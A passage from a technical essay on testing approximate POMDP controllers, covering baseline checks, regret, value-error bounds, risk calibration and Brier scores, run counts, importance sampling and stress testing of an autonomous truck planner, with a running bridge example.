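Computing time should be compared separately, because being faster does not make a controller a better approximation. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) compares a short-memory policy with SARSOP and notes that their times are hard to compare, since SARSOP does its work in advance and the short-memory policy plans during the run. Preparation time and time per decision are more useful when reported separately, along with the deadline for a decision. In the glucose tests by Liu and colleagues, the "POMDP" planner took about 62 milliseconds per decision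 and the risk gate took 4, but the controller needs only one decision every three minutes, so the planner could have searched nearly 3,000 times longer on the same laptop.

### Checking the baseline

When tested on its own objective and model, a near-exact planner should not do worse than a simpler controller by more than its error bound plus sampling error. Suppose a planner for the bridge problem is supposed to be within 0.5 of the optimum, but averages a cost of 6.0 while a simple rule averages 4.9. The error bound leaves 0.6 of the difference unexplained. The standard deviation of the cost is about 15 because a few runs end in failure. With 1,000 runs per controller, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 1.35, so chance could explain the remaining 0.6. With 10,000 runs per controller, the margin is about 0.43, so the remainder probably comes from a fault in the model, the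 solver or the scoring. Liu and colleagues' "POMDP" planner needed a check like this because it kept adults in range for less time than PID.

The planner's result should also settle as its search deepens. Suppose a planner for the bridge problem looks a fixed number of decisions ahead and counts no penalty for failing to arrive:

| Decisions ahead | Best first action | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
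| 1 | Wait | 0.5 |
| 2 | Wait | 1 |
| 4 | Wait | 2 |
| 8 | Wait | 4 |
| 16 | Inspect | 4.74 |
| 32 | Inspect | 4.88 |

The search has not converged by a depth of eight decisions, because the estimated cost still doubles each time the depth doubles. Checking only the chosen action would miss this, since doubling the depth never changes the action over this range.

*Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) includes a useful version of the baseline check. It uses SARSOP to compute bounds on the probability of completing a task, then simulates the resulting policy. The simulated success rate converges to SARSOP's lower bound, which is evidence that the solver, policy and simulator are consistent. The paper also uses that lower bound to measure how loose the QMDP and fast informed bounds are.

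A planner's theoretical guarantee can also support the check. *DESPOT* (2016) describes a tree-search planner that evaluates policies on a fixed set of sampled scenarios. Its guarantee holds relative to any other policy, including a simple baseline, but weakens as that policy gets larger.

The way runs start and end can bias the comparison. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) first estimated a controller's cost by averaging short episodes, but the resets between them biased the estimate. Its final estimate comes from one long episode, after a warm-up period. An insulin test has the same problem if every run starts with no active insulin.

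The paper also computes the exact costs of the optimal policy and of the best policy in a restricted class. Comparing a learned controller with both shows how much of its gap to the optimum comes from the restriction and how much from imperfect learning. A longer window might reduce the first part, and more or better training might reduce the second.

### Comparing decisions as well as outcomes

Two controllers can have similar average costs and still make different decisions, so a test should record how often their actions differ at the same belief. But some disagreements matter far more than others. Regret measures how much they matter. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) defines it for a whole policy as the optimal value minus the policy's value at a given belief. For a single decision with costs, it is

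$$g(b,a) = Q(b,a) - \min_{a'} Q(b,a'),$$

where $Q$ is the reference value, which assumes optimal decisions afterwards. At the start of the bridge problem, the regret is 0 for inspecting, 0.5 for waiting, 4.12 for the detour and 5.12 for the ramp.

A policy's total regret is the expected sum of these single-decision regrets over the beliefs it reaches, with later ones discounted if the task uses discounting. QMDP has a regret of 0.5 at each decision on the bridge, but it waits forever, so its total regret is infinite. The test therefore has to include beliefs that the approximate controller reaches, even if the reference never does.

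An average can hide rare, large mistakes. A regret of 50 in 1 per cent of decisions has the same average as a regret of 0.5 in all of them. *Probabilistic Loss and its Online Characterization for Simplified Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) treats the loss from a simplified decision as a random variable and computes the probability that it exceeds a chosen amount. *Region-Based Approximations for Planning in Stochastic Domains* (2013) reports the full distribution of completion times over 1,000 simulated trials and compares it with the distribution from trials in which an oracle gives the agent extra information about the state. The two distributions were close, which suggests the approximate policies were nearly optimal.

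### When an error in the values changes the choice

Suppose every approximate value $\hat Q$ is within $e$ of the reference value $Q$. Let $a^*$ be the best action under the reference and $\hat a$ the action with the lowest approximate cost. Then

$$Q(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat Q(\hat a) + e \;\le\; \hat Q(a^*) + e \;\le\; Q(a^*) + 2e.$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the lowest approximate cost. One choice therefore raises the cost by at most $2e$. If every action other than $a^*$ costs more than $Q(a^*) + 2e$, none of them can be $\hat a$, so $\hat a = a^*$.

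On the bridge, inspecting is better than waiting by 0.5, so any approximation with errors below 0.25 selects inspecting. QMDP's error for waiting is 3.98. The $2e$ bound therefore allows a loss of up to 7.96, but waiting once loses only 0.5.

The spread of the errors gives a tighter bound. If every error $\hat Q - Q$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the loss is at most $u - l$ by the same argument. An error that adds 100 to the cost of every action therefore causes no loss. For QMDP on the bridge, the errors lie between −3.98 and 0, so the loss is at most 3.98.

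In *Simplified decision making in the belief space using belief sparsification*, Elimelech and Indelman (2019) call two decision problems "action consistent" if they rank the actions in the same order. A simplified problem that is action consistent with the original has zero loss. They simplified a robot's belief only for choosing an action and kept the original belief for tracking its position. In a realistic simulation where the robot mapped its surroundings, this greatly reduced computing time with practically no loss in solution quality.

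The $2e$ limit applies to one decision. Over a discounted run it becomes $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200e$ at a discount factor of 0.99, and the value errors must stay within $e$ at every belief the controller reaches. Small value errors therefore guarantee less about a long run than about a single decision.

### Testing the risk estimate on every candidate action

A controller's log contains outcomes only for the actions it chose, so it cannot show that the predictor overestimated the risk of a rejected action. A simulator can, because the tester can return to the same situation and try every action:

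1. Record a set of histories from both controllers' runs.
2. For each history, draw a hidden state from the reference belief and reset the simulator to it.
3. Apply one candidate action, then follow a stated continuation policy to the end of the risk horizon.
4. Record whether the true state entered the unsafe region.
5. Repeat with many hidden states and with every candidate action.

Each run needs a newly drawn state because the risk estimate is conditional on the history. If the tester starts every run with a sound bridge, crossing appears to have no risk, although its true risk at that belief is 0.10. The tester must also count violations from the simulator's true state, whereas the glucose tests calculated "realised" risk with the controller's own formula. With 50 histories, ten candidate actions per history and 1,000 runs per action, the test takes half a million runs, but each lasts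 only as long as the risk horizon.

The first property to check is calibration. Among actions with a predicted risk near 0.20, about a fifth should lead to a violation. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that calibration alone isn't enough, using a predictor that always gives the average frequency of an event. Suppose half of the candidate actions have a risk of 0.02 and half a risk of 0.38. A predictor that always gives 0.20 is perfectly calibrated, but under a limit of 0.25 it approves every action, including the half that exceed the limit.

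The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), and it equals 0.160 for the constant predictor and 0.128 for one that predicts the true risks. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) extends the score to predictions made throughout a run and separates it into calibration and accuracy.

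A good overall score may be weak evidence that a predictor can distinguish safer actions from riskier ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studies language-model agents that state their confidence at each step. It warns that pooled scores reflect task difficulty and the agent's progress as well as foresight. A glucose predictor could similarly score well by identifying which patients often have lows, even if it cannot predict which dose is safer. The test should therefore also check whether the predictor ranks the candidate actions correctly within each history.

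A risk predictor can be calibrated over all candidate actions but miscalibrated over the ones the controller chooses. Suppose 20 actions each have a true risk of 0.10, and the predictor's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the controller picks the action with the lowest predicted risk, that prediction averages about 0.044, less than half the true risk. Because of this selection bias, the tester should report results separately for all candidates and for the chosen actions.

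Errors that change a decision deserve the most attention. *Sim2Act* (2026) trains a simulator by giving more weight to prediction errors that affect the ranking of actions. A risk test can do the same by using more histories in which two actions are nearly tied or a predicted risk is close to the limit.

### How many runs are enough

If a controller has no failures in $n$ independent runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is about $3/n$. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

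Comparing two controllers takes more. To distinguish failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each controller needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. For rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, this is about 4,700. Running both controllers with the same random disturbances can reduce the number, because some of the chance variation then cancels.

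Tail averages need many runs for the same reason. With 500 runs, as in the experiments by Pariente and Indelman, the estimate of CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ averages only 50 of them. In the bridge example, the standard errors would be about 6.5 for inspecting first (a CVaR of 29.9) and 8.8 for the detour (a CVaR of 45), so the test would often fail to separate the two plans even though the detour's CVaR is about 50 per cent higher. The test would need about 2,100 runs of each plan to have an 80 per cent chance of separating them.

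These counts assume independent runs. Fourteen days of data from each of ten virtual patients are not 140 independent results, because a patient who is hard to control is hard to control every day. Similarly, thousands of runs of one trained network measure that network's performance well but give little evidence of whether the training method would work again. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* requires at least three of five training seeds to agree, and reports mixed results as mixed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that some studies of autonomous driving give failure rates without indicating their statistical validity, which can mislead readers.

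### Simulating rare failures

If the failure rate is one in 10,000, plain simulation needs about a million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10 per cent. Simulating dangerous conditions more often and correcting for it, as in training a safety critic, is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of a set of disturbances $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability used in the simulation, then

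$$P(\text{failure}) = E_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Suppose a vehicle fails exactly when a fault with probability 0.0001 occurs. If the simulation raises that probability to 0.1, each failure gets a weight of 0.001, and 900 runs give the same relative precision as a million ordinary ones. The controller's belief update must still use the original probability of 0.0001, or the test will change the controller's behaviour.

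The method can badly underestimate the probability of failure if the simulation makes some other cause of failure less likely, because that cause will probably never appear. The estimate's apparent error will then be too small as well. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes an alternative, subset simulation, which splits a rare event into more common stages. For example, it might estimate the chance that two vehicles come within 10 metres, then the chance that they come within 5 metres given that they came within 10, and so on. Four stages with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 0.0001.

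Adaptive stress testing searches for failures without directly estimating how common they are. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances and earns reward for causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a commercial truck planner in a scenario where another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane. The disturbance is an error in the other vehicle's perceived position. The paper also tests diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the 30 per cent of runs that came closest to a collision, uses it to generate new runs, and repeats the process.

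Plain simulation found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent on the collision rate. Stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, and the diffusion method in 3.1 per cent of another 300. The errors in both methods were chosen deliberately, so neither figure estimates the truck's failure rate. The stress-testing failures tended to follow one pattern, and their errors were far less likely under the noise model, with an average log-likelihood of −2,870 compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method. This measure is hard to compare across runs of different lengths, however. Warner and colleagues concluded that stress testing was the more efficient search, while the diffusion method found more likely and more varied failures.

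Four of the diffusion method's nine collisions were classified as unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough. But an earlier mistake may have left the truck unable to stop in time. Replaying the same sensor errors with a reference planner would show whether better decisions could have prevented these collisions. Comparing two controllers also requires a separate search for each one's failures, because disturbances chosen to make one fail will usually make the other look better.

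### Finding where the approximation breaks

A single test setting shows whether an approximation works there, but not how close it is to failing. Varying the delay between an action and its harm, the value of information, and the model error can show where it fails.

A small increase in delay can sharply raise regret. On the bridge, adding one step to the ramp can push the crossing beyond a planner's horizon and raise the planner's regret from 0 to 5.12. A test with only short ramps would not reveal this jump.

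Suppose an inspection gives the correct reading with probability $q$. Changing $q$ varies both the value of information and the model error. The table compares the expected costs of three controllers. The first plans with the correct $q$, the second assumes that inspections are always right, and the third never inspects and takes the detour.

| Reliability $q$ | Correct model | Assumes perfect inspection | Never inspects |
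|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 6.57 | 6.57 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 9.94 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 11.62 | 9 |

The gap between never inspecting and the optimum shrinks as the inspection becomes less reliable, and reaches zero at $q$ of about 0.76. Below that, the simple rule is optimal, and the belief-space planner with the wrong sensor model does worse. A test that gives the planner a perfect model would not show this reversal. Errors in the assumed probability that the bridge is unsound matter less, because inspecting first is best over a wide range of these probabilities.

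### From small problems to large systems

An exact comparison is usually possible only on a small version of the real task. If the method fails there, that is strong evidence against it, because a larger system that contains the same situation can fail in the same way. For example, a delivery vehicle using QMDP might handle the rest of a road network well but wait forever at one uncertain bridge.

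Agreement on a small problem is weaker evidence. Larger systems may have longer delays, more hidden variables and histories that look alike but need different actions. They may also have more candidate actions, which worsens selection bias. In the earlier example with 20 actions, the lowest predicted risk averaged 0.044 when the true risk was 0.10. With 200 actions, it would average about 0.018.

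Testing on problems of increasing size helps show how regret changes with scale. If regret stays low as the size, delay and number of actions grow, the method is more likely to work on slightly larger problems. If regret is already rising at the largest size the reference method can solve, average regret on small problems is a poor predictor of regret on the full system.

On the full system, the tester can still bound the gap from both sides without knowing the optimum. A planner with extra information gives a lower bound on the best possible cost, and a slower, deeper search may find a policy that beats the controller. If the controller averages 6.0, the slower search averages 5.3 and the extra-information bound is 4.5, then the controller is between 0.7 and 1.5 above the optimum, apart from sampling error.

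*Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* made this kind of comparison for its short-memory policy, which took at most half a second per decision. The policy did at least as well as SARSOP on most instances. Its value was at most 20 per cent below the optimum on 60 per cent of them, but the gap may be larger on the rest.
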